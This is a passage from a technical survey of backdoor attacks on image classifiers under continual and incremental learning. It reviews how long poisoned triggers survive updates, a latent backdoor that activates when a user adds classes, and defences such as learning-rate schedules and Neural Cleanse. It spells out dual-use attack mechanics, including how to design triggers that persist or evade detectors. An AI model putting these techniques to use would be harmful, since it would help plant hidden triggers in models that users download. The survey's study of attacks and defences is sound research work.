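| 10% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

The gap is widest on MNIST, where a backdoor from the initial training lasted almost to the end of the experiment, while the success rate of one from an update was usually below 50% after the next update. Li and colleagues suggest that full training spreads the backdoor's features more broadly through the network, which makes them harder to remove. The length of training may also matter. The initial CIFAR-10 model was trained on its poisoned data for 48 passes, but an update made only five passes over its data. The experiments do not separate the effects of these two factors.

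The attacker is also more likely to be caught with this longer-lasting backdoor because, as Li and colleagues point out, an owner has more opportunity to inspect a model before deploying it than between updates.

How long a backdoor survives also depends on the network. With 5% poison in the first update, the backdoor survived 3.2 updates in DenseNet-121 and 2.4 in ResNet-9. In ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet-9, its success rate fell below 50% at the first clean update, whatever the poison ratio. Li and colleagues had no explanation for this.

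### Why more poison can shorten a backdoor's life

On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20% of the initial training data instead of 1% cut survivability from 7.4 updates to 1.6, the opposite of what the distance bound suggests. Li and colleagues called the result surprising and left it to future work.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) offers a likely explanation. Min, Qin and colleagues planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on a small set of clean images, with no drift. At poison ratios of 10% and 20%, fine-tuning worked well against a patch trigger, and retraining only the last layer brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. Both methods failed at ratios of 5% and below. With 1% poison, the patch still worked on 99.83% of images after the whole network was fine-tuned.

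In a two-dimensional map of the features that the network computes just before its last layer, images with a Blend trigger formed their own cluster when the poison ratio was 10%. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with clean images of the attacker's target class.

This difference could explain the result. If triggered images have their own region of feature space, no clean image keeps the last layer's response there fixed, and small changes elsewhere can alter it. If they share a region with clean images of aeroplanes, for example, every clean aeroplane in the new data trains the network to keep labelling that region "aeroplane". Ordinary training then protects the backdoor, much as EWC protects a weight that both the patch and the digits use.

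A map of features is weak evidence by itself, because reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances. Min and colleagues also tested directly whether moving the features removes the backdoor. They replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and trained the rest of the network on clean data, which forced the features to move. The ASR of the patch at 1% poison fell from 100% to 3.18%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.6%.

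The distance bound does not capture this because it depends only on how far the poison moves the weights, not on which features the backdoor comes to share with clean images. But the explanation does not cover every column of the table. For backdoors planted in ResNet-9 by an update, more poison lengthened survival from 1.8 updates to 3.4. In DenseNet-121, survival rose with the poison ratio up to 5% and then collapsed. A few passes over rare poisoned images may leave a weak backdoor, so extra poison helps until the triggered images begin to separate from the rest. Nobody has tested this on these models. On MNIST, the poison ratio made no consistent difference to survival.

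### Visible triggers and larger drift

Enlarging the trigger lengthened survival more reliably than adding poison did. Backdoors planted in the first CIFAR-10 update survived 2.4 updates with the 4-by-4 square, 5.0 with an 8-by-8 square, and 12.2 with a 16-by-16 square. The largest square covers a quarter of the picture, so anyone looking through the training images is likely to notice it. Li and colleagues suggest that everyday objects might be a better compromise for an attacker, since they can be large without looking out of place.

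The trigger's position also had an effect. The backdoor survived 5.4 updates when the trigger was a small square in the centre of the image, but only 1.4 when the square was in the top left corner. Objects in CIFAR-10 are mostly in the centre, and Li and colleagues think a trigger is harder to forget when it is in the part of the image the network relies on. This would fit Min and colleagues' account, although neither study checked whether central triggers share more features with clean images.

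Drift usually made the backdoor fade faster. Without drift, a trigger from the first CIFAR-10 update survived 3.4 further updates. Survival fell to 2.4 with two degrees of image rotation per update and to 1.8 with six. Hue changes had a stronger effect. The trigger stayed above 25% for 9.6 updates without drift, but for 1.4 at the largest hue step. Brightness was an exception, because survival at the 50% threshold fell from 3.6 updates to 2.0 and then rose to 4.0 at the largest step.

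The result without drift matters for the theory because its data come closest to the theorem's assumption. Fresh clean images alone gradually weakened the backdoor, even though they contained nothing new for the network to adapt to. Drift weakens the backdoor further by forcing larger changes in the weights. Earlier studies of ordinary continual learning found that a network forgets an old task faster when the new task is less similar to it.

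An attacker who can keep adding poisoned data can make a backdoor survive more updates. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor at a poisoning ratio of 5%, then poisoned each later update at a much lower ratio. One poisoned image in 2,000 was enough to keep the ASR above 50% for all 14 updates.

### A learning rate that rises and then falls

The owner can make the model forget the backdoor faster by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, survivability fell from 2.4 updates at the default learning rate of 0.01 to 0.8 at 0.05 and 0.2 at 0.1. At 0.5, the backdoor never survived an update. Longer training helped less. Going through each update's data 20 times instead of five reduced survivability from 2.4 to 1.2.

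However, a constant high learning rate damages the model, because large steps keep the weights jumping around a good solution without settling. In the 2023 revision, such a rate cut clean accuracy to 91% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues therefore used slanted triangular learning rates, a schedule originally designed for fine-tuning language models. The rate rises linearly from zero to a high peak and then falls back to zero. The large steps in the middle move the weights far from the poisoned solution, and the small steps at the end let the model converge again. This usually removed the backdoor in a single update, while clean accuracy stayed near 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10.

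In the 2022 version, the 16-by-16 square still survived one further update on average when planted in a CIFAR-10 update. When the attacker kept adding poison, one poisoned image in 2,000 again kept the ASR above 50% for all 14 updates, despite the schedule. At one in 10,000, the schedule cut survivability from 8.4 updates to 0.4.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, reached a similar result with a schedule that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. They took a pre-trained model with a BadNets backdoor, gave it a new last layer, and trained it on CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 passes through the data. Their schedule reduced it to 9.6% within three passes and kept clean accuracy at 93.6%. They too found that high learning rates made the model forget the trigger and low rates preserved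 its accuracy. They poisoned 10% of the data in every attack, so they did not test the method at the low ratios where Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning fails.

A low ASR does not prove that the backdoor has left the weights. Sha and colleagues needed two passes through poisoned data to replant a backdoor in a model their method had cleaned, but seven to plant it in a model that had never had one. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in three purpose-built cleaning methods. After a few passes through data with a small number of poisoned examples, the ASR in the cleaned models rose above 80% in most cases, while models that had never been poisoned resisted the same treatment. Survivability counts measure only whether the trigger works at the time of the test, so they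 cannot show whether ordinary updates leave similar traces.

### Limits of the evidence

Li and colleagues name two main limits of their study. It uses only two small, widely used image datasets, and its drift comes from controlled changes to the images. Rotating every picture by the same angle is much more regular than the changes in images from a deployed camera. They call for tests on broader and more realistic kinds of drift, and for more theory on how updates and forgetting are related.

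Some of that work has since appeared, including *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025), which studies the question in language models. Li and colleagues also tested whether backdoor detectors still work on a half-forgotten backdoor, which matters because an owner may inspect a model before it has fully forgotten the backdoor.

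## Poisoned data in eleven incremental learners

Li and colleagues measured how long backdoors last under ordinary fine-tuning. Other researchers planted backdoors in networks that use a method to reduce forgetting. The first to do so asked whether poisoned data in a later task can damage an earlier one.

### False memories

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a network on five MNIST tasks with EWC. To make the network fail on the first task, their attacker adds a small grey square to 1% of the images in later tasks and gives those images a false label, leaving the first task's training data unchanged. At test time, the attacker puts the same square on images from the first task. Umer and colleagues called the result a "false memory", by analogy with people whose memory of an event changes after someone misinforms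 them about it.

*Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) extended the attack to SI and generative replay. It also replaced the square with a frame around the digit too faint for a person to see, with pixels raised from 0 to only 0.03. In both studies the attacker could poison all four later tasks. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) let the attacker poison only the last of these tasks.

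One of their 2022 experiments used deep generative replay (DGR) on five tasks, each with the ten digits rotated by a different angle, in the class-incremental setting. Without an attack, the network classified 73% of the first task's images correctly. After they poisoned 1% of the last task's data and put the frame on every first-task test image except the zeros, it classified 8% correctly. Accuracy on the other four tasks changed by at most five percentage points.

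That result depends on which images the attacker poisons. Umer and Polikar pointed out in 2021 that DGR keeps replaying clean images of the first task, which is a built-in defence. Their attacker gets around it by taking images from the first task, adding the frame and a false label, and putting them in the last task's data. The network therefore trains on triggered first-task images shortly before the test, so the drop to 8% is poor evidence that a backdoor learned on one task spreads to another. It is also no evidence of persistence, because no clean training follows the poisoning.

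In the 2022 study, the attacker poisoned only images from the last task against EWC and SI, yet first-task accuracy fell from 88% to between 10% and 14%. The backdoor spread backwards between tasks that look alike, since they show the same digits at angles no more than 60 degrees apart. Umer and colleagues' 2020 experiment on Permuted MNIST, where the tasks look nothing alike, found a much weaker effect. When they poisoned only the last task and put the square on half of the first task's test images, accuracy fell from 98% to 91%, which implies that the network still classified about 85% of the triggered images correctly. That share was about 39% when they poisoned all four later tasks. The two experiments also used different triggers and settings, so task similarity may not be the only reason for the gap.

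### Eleven learners and a checkerboard

Zhong and colleagues wanted a single trigger that works on every task, whichever task the attacker poisons. They trained networks on the ten tasks of Permuted MNIST and poisoned either the first task or the last. The trigger was a 6-by-6 checkerboard in the upper left corner. At the highest poison ratio, 5%, they added 3,000 images with the checkerboard, all labelled as the task's first class, to the task's 60,000. The attack was untargeted. After the tenth task, they tested each network on clean and triggered images from all ten tasks, and they repeated every experiment three times.

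| Family | Learners | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters | XdG | Task-incremental |
| Regularization | EWC, online EWC, SI, LwF | Task- and domain-incremental |
| Replay of generated images | DGR, DGR with distillation, RtF | All three |
| Replay of stored images | ER, A-GEM | All three |
| Replay of stored images | iCaRL | Class-incremental |

DGR with distillation labels its generated images using the old classifier's full set of probabilities instead of its top answer. RtF (replay through feedback) builds the generator into the classifier, and ER (experience replay) simply replays stored examples from a buffer. iCaRL also stores examples, but it assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples have the most similar features on average.

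In the domain- and class-incremental settings, accuracy on triggered images from the poisoned task fell to nearly zero for every learner. The trigger also worked on tasks the attacker had not poisoned. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of a DGR network, accuracy on triggered images also fell to nearly zero in all nine later tasks. They tested after the tenth task, so the backdoor had survived nine rounds of clean training.

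Most learners were highly vulnerable at poison ratios above 1%, and all of them lost some accuracy at 0.1%, or 60 images. With 0.1% poison in the first task, an EWC network in the domain-incremental setting classified 14.48% of triggered images correctly, averaged over all ten tasks. That is about 80 percentage points below its accuracy without an attack, and close to the 10% it would score by labeling every image a 0.

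The Fisher information is unlikely to explain the EWC result. In the earlier example, a weight that only the patch uses would shrink to less than 1% of its original value at a poison ratio of 0.1%. Since the backdoor survived, either the clean images barely pulled on its weights or it shared weights used to recognize the digits. In the first case, the backdoor would have survived without EWC.

When 0.1% of a task's images are poisoned, a replay buffer of 200 images drawn at random from that task usually contains no poisoned image. If a backdoor regularly survives in a learner with a buffer that small, replaying poisoned examples cannot be the usual reason.

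### The missing control

The natural way to settle these doubts is to compare the results with those of a poisoned network that has no protection against forgetting, such as one trained by plain fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues do not list plain fine-tuning among their eleven learners, although the public code they used includes it. As another control, they tested never-poisoned networks on triggered images, which shows how much harm the checkerboard does simply by covering part of the picture.

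Other studies suggest that plain fine-tuning might also have kept the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' MNIST experiments, backdoors from the initial training survived nearly all of the clean updates. Permuted MNIST changes the images far more between tasks than their small rotations did, but van de Ven and Tolias found that an unprotected network still classified most clean images correctly after all ten tasks in the domain-incremental setting. If a network retains most of what it learned about the digits without protection, it could retain a backdoor too.

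LwF's penalty should not help preserve the network's response to a patch that never appears in the new images. Yet Zhong and colleagues make no exception for LwF when they describe how the trigger spreads in the domain-incremental setting. Either the backdoor lasted without help from the penalty, or forgetting accounts for part of the low accuracy. Forgetting is a real possibility because LwF reached only 72.6% on clean images in van de Ven and Tolias's version of this test, less than the network with no protection against forgetting.

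The domain-incremental setting also makes it easier for the trigger to spread, because all ten tasks use the same ten output units. A network that learns to associate the checkerboard with 0 in the first task can give that answer in the fifth without further training. The class-incremental setting is a stricter test because each shuffle has its own ten classes, so the output unit from the first task must score higher than the units trained in later tasks.

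Accuracy on triggered images is an indirect measure of a backdoor, because poisoned data can harm other tasks even without a trigger. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with EWC and LwF in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. They blurred or otherwise corrupted the images of one task, kept the correct labels, and found that accuracy on clean images fell in both earlier and later tasks. The same corruption did not hurt other classes when they trained on all the data together. To avoid mistaking such harm for a backdoor, Zhong and colleagues also test each network on clean images. But they do not report how often triggered images receive the attacker's label, so readers cannot calculate persistence as a ratio of attack success rates (ASRs).

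The experiments show that a backdoor triggered by a plain patch can survive nine tasks of clean training in a small network trained on MNIST, under several common incremental learning methods. It is unknown how much of that survival is due to the methods.

### When the network knows the task

Zhong and colleagues found that the trigger caused large losses of accuracy across tasks in four of the five learners for which they present task-incremental results. This happened even though each task in task-incremental learning has its own output units, which should make it harder for a trigger to spread.

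The tasks still share their hidden layers, which is probably how the damage spreads. If the checkerboard changes the hidden units' activity strongly enough, the fifth task's output units receive a pattern that no longer resembles any digit, and the network answers wrongly. Any wrong answer is enough for an untargeted attack, but the network need not give a particular one, so an attacker who wanted stop signs classified as speed-limit signs might gain nothing.

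The exception was XdG, where the spread to other tasks was much smaller. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between subnetworks. This result agrees with the prediction that XdG would keep a trigger from working well outside the poisoned task. Within that task, the same isolation can help the attacker. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a backdoor becomes difficult to remove once a designer freezes the part of the network that learned the poisoned task.

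### Why poison spreads forwards more easily than backwards

Poisoning the last task damaged the other tasks less than poisoning the first. A backdoor planted in the DGR network's last task reduced accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks by only about 30%.

Zhong and colleagues explain the difference as a competition between the digit and the patch, both present in a triggered image. If the poison comes last, the network has already learned to classify the earlier tasks by their digits, and the method against forgetting preserves this reliance on digits even when a patch appears. If the poison comes first, the network quickly learns to rely on the patch, a much easier cue than a digit's shape, and the method against forgetting preserves that reliance while the network learns the later tasks.

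Another, simpler reason for DGR is that the two backdoors get very different amounts of training. During the Nth task, that task's data accounts for 1/N of the loss, so poison that makes up 5% of the tenth task's data accounts for only 0.5% of the loss. The same share of poison in the first task accounts for 5% of the loss during that task. If the generator keeps reproducing the patch at the same rate, this falls to 2.5% during the second task, 1.7% during the third, and 0.5% by the tenth. Over ten tasks of equal length, the network would then train on the first task's backdoor about 29 times as much as on the last task's.

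This calculation does not apply to EWC, which replays nothing, yet Umer and colleagues' 2020 results on Permuted MNIST show weak backward spread with it. Some version of the competition that Zhong and colleagues describe may well contribute. Nobody has tested this by giving an early and a late backdoor equal amounts of training.

The asymmetry hinders an attacker less when several institutions take turns training one model in a repeating cycle. Zhong and colleagues observe that every institution that trained the model before the attack will train it again afterwards, so the backdoor can reach all of them by spreading forwards.

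### How the trigger gets into generated images

The generator in the DGR experiments is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. Van de Ven and Tolias used lists of 100 numbers. The trained generator produces a new image from a list of random numbers.

Zhong and colleagues tested such a generator by attacking Split MNIST. They poisoned the first task, which contains only 0s and 1s, and examined the images replayed during the third task. The checkerboard appeared in some of the generated 0s and 1s, and also in some of the 2s and 3s, although the second task's real images were all clean.

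A likely explanation is that the generator encodes the patch separately from the digit's shape, so random inputs can produce the patch on any digit. The old classifier still has the backdoor and tends to label a 3 with a checkerboard as the attacker's class. Replay thus produces poisoned examples of digits the attacker never had access to, and the model trains on them in later tasks. That would also help explain why the trigger works so well on every task after the first.

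Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, measured how often a generator reproduces a trigger. They used Split MNIST and a different kind of generator, and trained a detector that recognized triggered images with 97% accuracy. When the trigger was a white square in the top left corner, it appeared in almost the same share of generated images as of training images. They then poisoned 25% of the original images and trained a new classifier on generated images alone. The square still had an ASR of 100%.

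The result was very different when a second network designed a separate trigger for each image. Even when 90% of the training images carried a trigger of this kind, only about 40% of the generated images did. A new classifier trained on generated images had an ASR of zero. The generator had learned the common features of the images but not the complicated relation between each image and its trigger.

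Poisoned data can still do harm after the trigger is lost. The generated images often kept their false labels, so the network learned to misclassify ordinary digits. Kang and colleagues used this effect to make networks forget past tasks. When they poisoned 25% of the training images, accuracy on clean images from those tasks fell to around 25%.

For a fixed patch, these measurements support the prediction that generative replay preserves a backdoor as long as the generator reproduces it, but they cover only one round of copying. Kang and colleagues trained a separate generator on each task's real data. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the generator learns from its own earlier output, so small losses could add up over many tasks.

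### Poison spread over several tasks

An attacker who can poison more than one task needs less poison in each. Zhong and colleagues poisoned the second, fifth and eighth tasks of Permuted MNIST at a ratio of 1%, in the domain-incremental setting. Four learners did at least as badly on triggered images as they had with 5% poison in a single task. The attack used 1,800 poisoned images in total instead of 3,000.

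The trigger can also be split across tasks. The attack still worked when the poisoned images in each task contained only two of the checkerboard's six rows and the full checkerboard appeared only at test time. The model's owner might still find the poisoned images with activation clustering, a defence that sorts training images by how the network responds to them.

Longer training sequences give an attacker more chances. If each of n tasks has an independent probability p of containing poison, the probability that at least one does is

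1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.3 and ten tasks, this probability is 97%, compared with 30% for a model trained once. Zhong and colleagues chose this value of p as an illustration. Independence is also an assumption, and it may fail if one careless supplier provides the data for many tasks or one careful owner checks them all.

Spreading the poison across tasks strengthens the attack but makes the experiment a weaker test of persistence. Only two clean tasks followed the last poisoned one, and each new dose could restore what previous tasks had erased, as Li and colleagues' repeated small doses did under ordinary fine-tuning.

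### Weaker results on colour photographs

Zhong and colleagues repeated the attacks on colour photographs in the class-incremental setting. They tested four replay learners on Split CIFAR-10, poisoning the first or the fifth task. They also tested one of the four on CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes divided into ten tasks. The trigger still spread between tasks and the distributed attack still worked, but both effects were weaker than on MNIST.

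They suggest that the attack is weaker on CIFAR than on MNIST because of the learners. Existing methods handle MNIST very well but forget much of what they learn about CIFAR, and they may forget the backdoor too. On this view, better methods against forgetting would make the attack stronger. But the difference may come partly from the data and the networks. Li and colleagues' backdoors from initial training also faded faster on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though clean accuracy stayed high without any method against forgetting.

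Lin and colleagues provide a partial check with three newer replay methods that perform far better on CIFAR-10. They poisoned a small share of every task's data with a BadNets patch. On CIFAR-10, all three methods ended with clean accuracies between 93% and 95%, but their ASRs were 13%, 34% and 52%. On CIFAR-100, the most accurate method had a clean accuracy of 59% and an ASR below 1%, while the other two had clean accuracies of 31% and 33% and ASRs above 40%.

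High accuracy on old tasks does not guarantee a strong backdoor. Each figure comes from a single run, and because every task contained poison, a low ASR could mean that the network never learned the trigger well. But the figures fit later findings that plain triggers fade during continual learning, which led other attackers to look for weights that change less.

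## A backdoor that activates only when new classes are added

*Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a backdoor that does nothing until the victim updates the model. In the experiments described so far, the backdoor works from the start and has to survive later training. Here, the attacker trains an image classifier and publishes it for others to download. A user then adds new classes, using only clean data. After this update, the model tends to classify any image of an old class that carries the trigger as one of the new classes. The attacker has no access to the user's training and does not need to know which classes the user will add.

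### Lowering every score by the same amount

A classifier computes a raw score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Jiang and colleagues alter the published model so that the trigger lowers the scores of all its classes by the same amount. The prediction doesn't change because the scores stay in the same order.

Suppose a model with three classes gives an image the scores 8, 3 and 1. The trigger lowers each score by 7, to 1, −4 and −6, so the first class still scores highest. The user then adds a fourth class, whose score the trigger does not affect. If the image scores 2 on the new class, the model still assigns the clean image to the first class, by 8 to 2, but assigns the triggered image to the new class, by 2 to 1. The attack succeeds whenever the trigger lowers the old classes' scores by more than the gap between the highest old score and the highest new score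 on the clean image, which is 6 here.

The drop does not show up in the published model's probabilities either. Softmax, the function that turns scores z into probabilities p, divides the exponential of each score by the sum over all classes. If every score falls by d, the factor e^(−d) cancels:

exp(z_k − d) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − d) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = p_k

In the example, the three original classes have probabilities of 99.2%, 0.7% and 0.1% with or without the trigger. Once the fourth class is added, the drop in their scores no longer cancels out, because the new class's score does not fall with them. The trigger now raises the new class's probability from 0.2% to 73%.

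### Why distillation cannot correct the shift

Many class-incremental methods use distillation, the penalty behind LwF, to keep the updated network's probabilities for the old classes close to the old network's. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, give the gradient of this penalty for the score of class k as (q_k − p_k)/T, where q_k is the updated network's softened probability, p_k is the old network's, and T is the softening temperature. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero. Distillation therefore never pushes all the old scores up or down together, though it can move one relative to another.

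Sun, Ren and colleagues (2024) also conclude, in *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation*, that even when two networks' probabilities match perfectly, their scores can still differ by a constant, which can vary from image to image. If a triggered image got into the user's data, the distillation penalty would therefore be the same whether the network kept the drop or lost it.

The ordinary classification loss covers old and new classes together, so it does change with the drop. In the example, this loss is 0.01 for the clean image and 1.32 for the triggered image with its correct label. Training on correctly labeled triggered images would repair the model, but the user has none.

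Distillation has a similar gap on clean images. In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in five steps and tested it on 8,000 images of old classes. Without distillation, the network mistook 1,333 of these images for other old classes and 4,027 for new classes. With distillation, the first number fell to 1,012, but the second rose to 4,314. They point out that the distillation penalty compares only the old classes with one another, so it can stay low when the network assigns an old image to a new class.

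They also found that the output weights for new classes grow much larger than those for old ones, mainly because the network trains on few old examples. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) traces the same bias to the last layer. This bias already favours the new classes, so the attacker needs a smaller drop.

Some methods match raw scores instead of probabilities. The method in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), for example, stores old examples along with the network's scores for them. An equal drop would not cancel in such a method, but this wouldn't help the user, because the stored scores for a triggered image would come from the backdoored network and matching them would preserve the drop.

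### The whole network or a single neuron

In the basic version of the attack, the provider first searches for a small square pattern that makes the original model's probabilities nearly equal, and then fine-tunes the model on clean images, images with this trigger and images with a random patch. If f is the original model and f′ the published one, the aim is

f′(x) ≈ f(x), f′(x + random patch) ≈ f(x), f′(x + trigger) ≈ f(x) − d

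A second loss term penalizes incorrect labels in all three cases. The network learns from the random patches to respond to one exact pattern and ignore others in the same place.

The other version uses one neuron in the layer before the output to lower the old classes' scores. The provider trains the network so that the trigger drives this neuron to a high value while its response to images without the trigger stays normal. The provider then connects the neuron to every old class with the same large negative weight, so a high value lowers all the old scores equally. The new classes get fresh weights when the user adds them, so the neuron does not lower their scores.

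Jiang and colleagues argue that later training leaves these weights almost unchanged because the neuron does not affect the classification, but this is true only until the user adds a class. The neuron then affects the choice between old and new classes, and clean data can change its weights because Jiang and colleagues pick a neuron that is highly active on clean images. Images of the new class lower the old classes' weights further, while images of an old class raise that class's weight. These opposing effects both shrink as the network becomes confident, which may be why the weights survive, though nobody has measured this.

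### Success rates

Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of adding classes. The first is end-to-end incremental learning (EEIL), which Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues (2018) introduced in *End-to-End Incremental Learning*. EEIL keeps a small set of old images, trains the whole network with a classification loss and distillation, and then fine-tunes it on equal numbers of images per class. In the second, the user still has all the old training data and fine-tunes the whole network on old and new images together, which takes about as much computation as training a new model.

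The table gives the ASR after the update. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Dataset | Old classes | New classes | Version | ASR, all old data kept | ASR, EEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 1 | Basic | 79.8% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 1 | Single neuron | 99.95% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8 | 2 | Basic | 77.6% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8 | 2 | Single neuron | 95.8% | 100% |
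| GTSRB | 38 | 5 | Basic | 99.95% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 38 | 5 | Single neuron | 100% | 100% |

Clean accuracy after the update was never more than one percentage point below that of a model extended from a clean original.

Keeping all the old data did not protect the user because the backdoor came entirely from the downloaded weights. The old data were clean, unlike in Li and colleagues' retraining experiments, so training from random weights on the same images would avoid the backdoor.

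The basic version did worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the user kept all the old data. More training on old images may have reduced the drop, or EEIL may have favoured the new classes more than training on all the data did. The results with random patches fit the second explanation, since these patches "succeeded" on 4% to 7% of images under EEIL but on less than 2% when the user had all the data.

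Jiang and colleagues describe ASR as the share of triggered images that the model puts in any wrong class. But on CIFAR-10, the random patch had an ASR of only 1.7% in a model that got about 11% of clean images wrong. They probably counted only images that moved to a new class, which is the better measure of this attack.

These results cannot show whether the number of new classes matters. It ranges from one to five, but each number was tested on a different dataset.

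The size and position of the trigger mattered little for the single-neuron version. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was at least 99.9% with square triggers 4, 5 or 6 pixels wide and in all three positions tested. But larger and more central triggers lasted much longer under Li and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning. The difference makes sense if the trigger only has to activate one neuron whose output weights already cause the misclassification.

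Jiang and colleagues expect the attack to work with other class-incremental methods, but they tested only these two. The attack may not work with iCaRL, which classifies images by their features rather than output scores, so lower scores for the old classes would not by themselves favour a new one. It should also fail in task-incremental learning, because old classes never compete with new ones.

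### Tests against three defences

A user could inspect the model after downloading it or after extending it. Jiang and colleagues tested three defences on models extended with EEIL, and two of them on the published models too.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model classify any image as that class. It flags a model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. The published models looked as normal as clean ones, since none of their classes is the attacker's target. Neural Cleanse did not flag the extended models either, and the patches it found did not resemble the real trigger.

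STRIP overlays other images on a suspect image. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger is probably controlling it. In the published models, STRIP gave similar results for triggered and clean images, and in most of the extended models the two were hard to tell apart. This is largely because the random patches used in training make the trigger fail when another image shows through it. When Jiang and colleagues left these patches out, STRIP could detect triggered images in the extended model, and both models looked more suspicious under Neural Cleanse.

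Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images. It quickly lowered the basic version's attack success rate while clean accuracy stayed high. It failed against the single-neuron version, whose neuron the provider had chosen for its high activity on clean images.

The backdoor has some effect even before the update. On GTSRB, the trigger lowered the published model's accuracy to 73% in the basic version and 82% in the single-neuron version, compared with 92% for a clean model with the same patch. A user who knew the trigger could notice this drop, but users normally don't know it.

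Jiang and colleagues suggest resetting the output layer before adding classes, which would erase the negative weights but also much of what the model knows about the old classes. Because the trigger lowers the old classes' scores equally, the user could instead subtract the average of the old classes' output weights from each of them, and do the same with their constant terms. This changes no prediction among the old classes, but it removes any drop they share. In the example, the clean scores 8, 3 and 1 and the triggered scores 1, −4 and −6 both become 4, −1 and −3. Jiang and colleagues did not test this. The trigger would still drive the neuron to an abnormal value, so the new class's own weight on it could still sway some predictions.

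### The update completes the backdoor

The usual persistence ratio is not meaningful for this attack, because the published model has no target class for triggered images. The trigger lowers the scores of the old classes, and this effect must persist through the user's update. The update completes the backdoor by adding a class whose score the trigger does not lower.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how much of the drop in scores survives the update, and the ASR is a poor measure of it. If the trigger in the example had lowered the scores by 14 and the update had halved the effect, the new class would still have scored highest. The ASR could therefore stay near 100% through several updates and then fall sharply. Jiang and colleagues added classes only once, so it is unknown how long the drop lasts. Updates that add no classes, such as those for drift, would not activate the backdoor, but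 they might weaken it.

Other attacks also use the victim's training to switch on a backdoor. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) plant an ordinary backdoor, then retrain only some of the layers so that the model labels triggered images correctly. The victim's fine-tuning disrupts this partial correction and restores the backdoor, even when no new class is added. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) also suppress a backdoor before release. Fine-tuning the whole model on clean data raised the backdoor's ASR by an average of 57 percentage points.

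### Who chooses the wrong label

The attacker can only make the model assign triggered images to a new class, and the user decides what the new classes are. If there are several, the attacker cannot choose which one the images are assigned to. Jiang and colleagues found that, in the single-neuron version, triggered images go to the new class with the largest weight from the poisoned neuron. These weights depend on the user's random starting values and training data.

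They suggest planting several triggers in the hope that one leads to a useful class. If there are five new classes and each trigger independently leads to one at random, a single trigger has a 20% chance of leading to a particular class, and with ten triggers there is an 89% chance that at least one does. The attacker would still need to query the finished model to learn which class each trigger leads to.

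An attacker who wants more control needs to know more about the victim's plans. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) ties the trigger to the internal features of one chosen class, such as one person's face, and then removes that class from the model before release. The trigger works once a user adds the person back. The attacker needs pictures of the target and relies on the user to leave the early layers frozen. Jin and colleagues report that the ASR falls from 99% to 0% if the user trains every layer. Jin and colleagues' own attack survives such training and also targets a chosen class, but the attacker must guess the user's task well enough to collect similar data.

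*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* presents an attack that makes a model classify triggered images as a chosen label, and that still works after a series of class-incremental updates. The attack ties the trigger to the network's early layers, which change less than the later ones as the model learns new classes.

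## Backdoors placed in the weights that change least

An attacker who cannot control later training can still choose where in the network to put the backdoor. Guo and colleagues started from the premise that ordinary backdoors fade during later training. They measured how much a network's weights change as it learns one task after another, and designed attacks that place the backdoor in the weights that change least.

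### Attention moves from the patch to the dog

Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the five tasks of Split CIFAR-10 and planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first task: a fixed BadNets patch, a patch that varies from image to image, and a faint clean-label pattern. When they used LwF to reduce forgetting, the backdoors' attack success rates averaged 75%, 74% and 73% over the five tasks, and fell as the network learned more tasks.

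The average ASR can be 75% even when the trigger no longer works after the last task. For example, ASRs of 100%, 95%, 85%, 60% and 35% after the five tasks would average 75%, but the final 35% is below the 50% a network would reach by guessing between a task's two classes.

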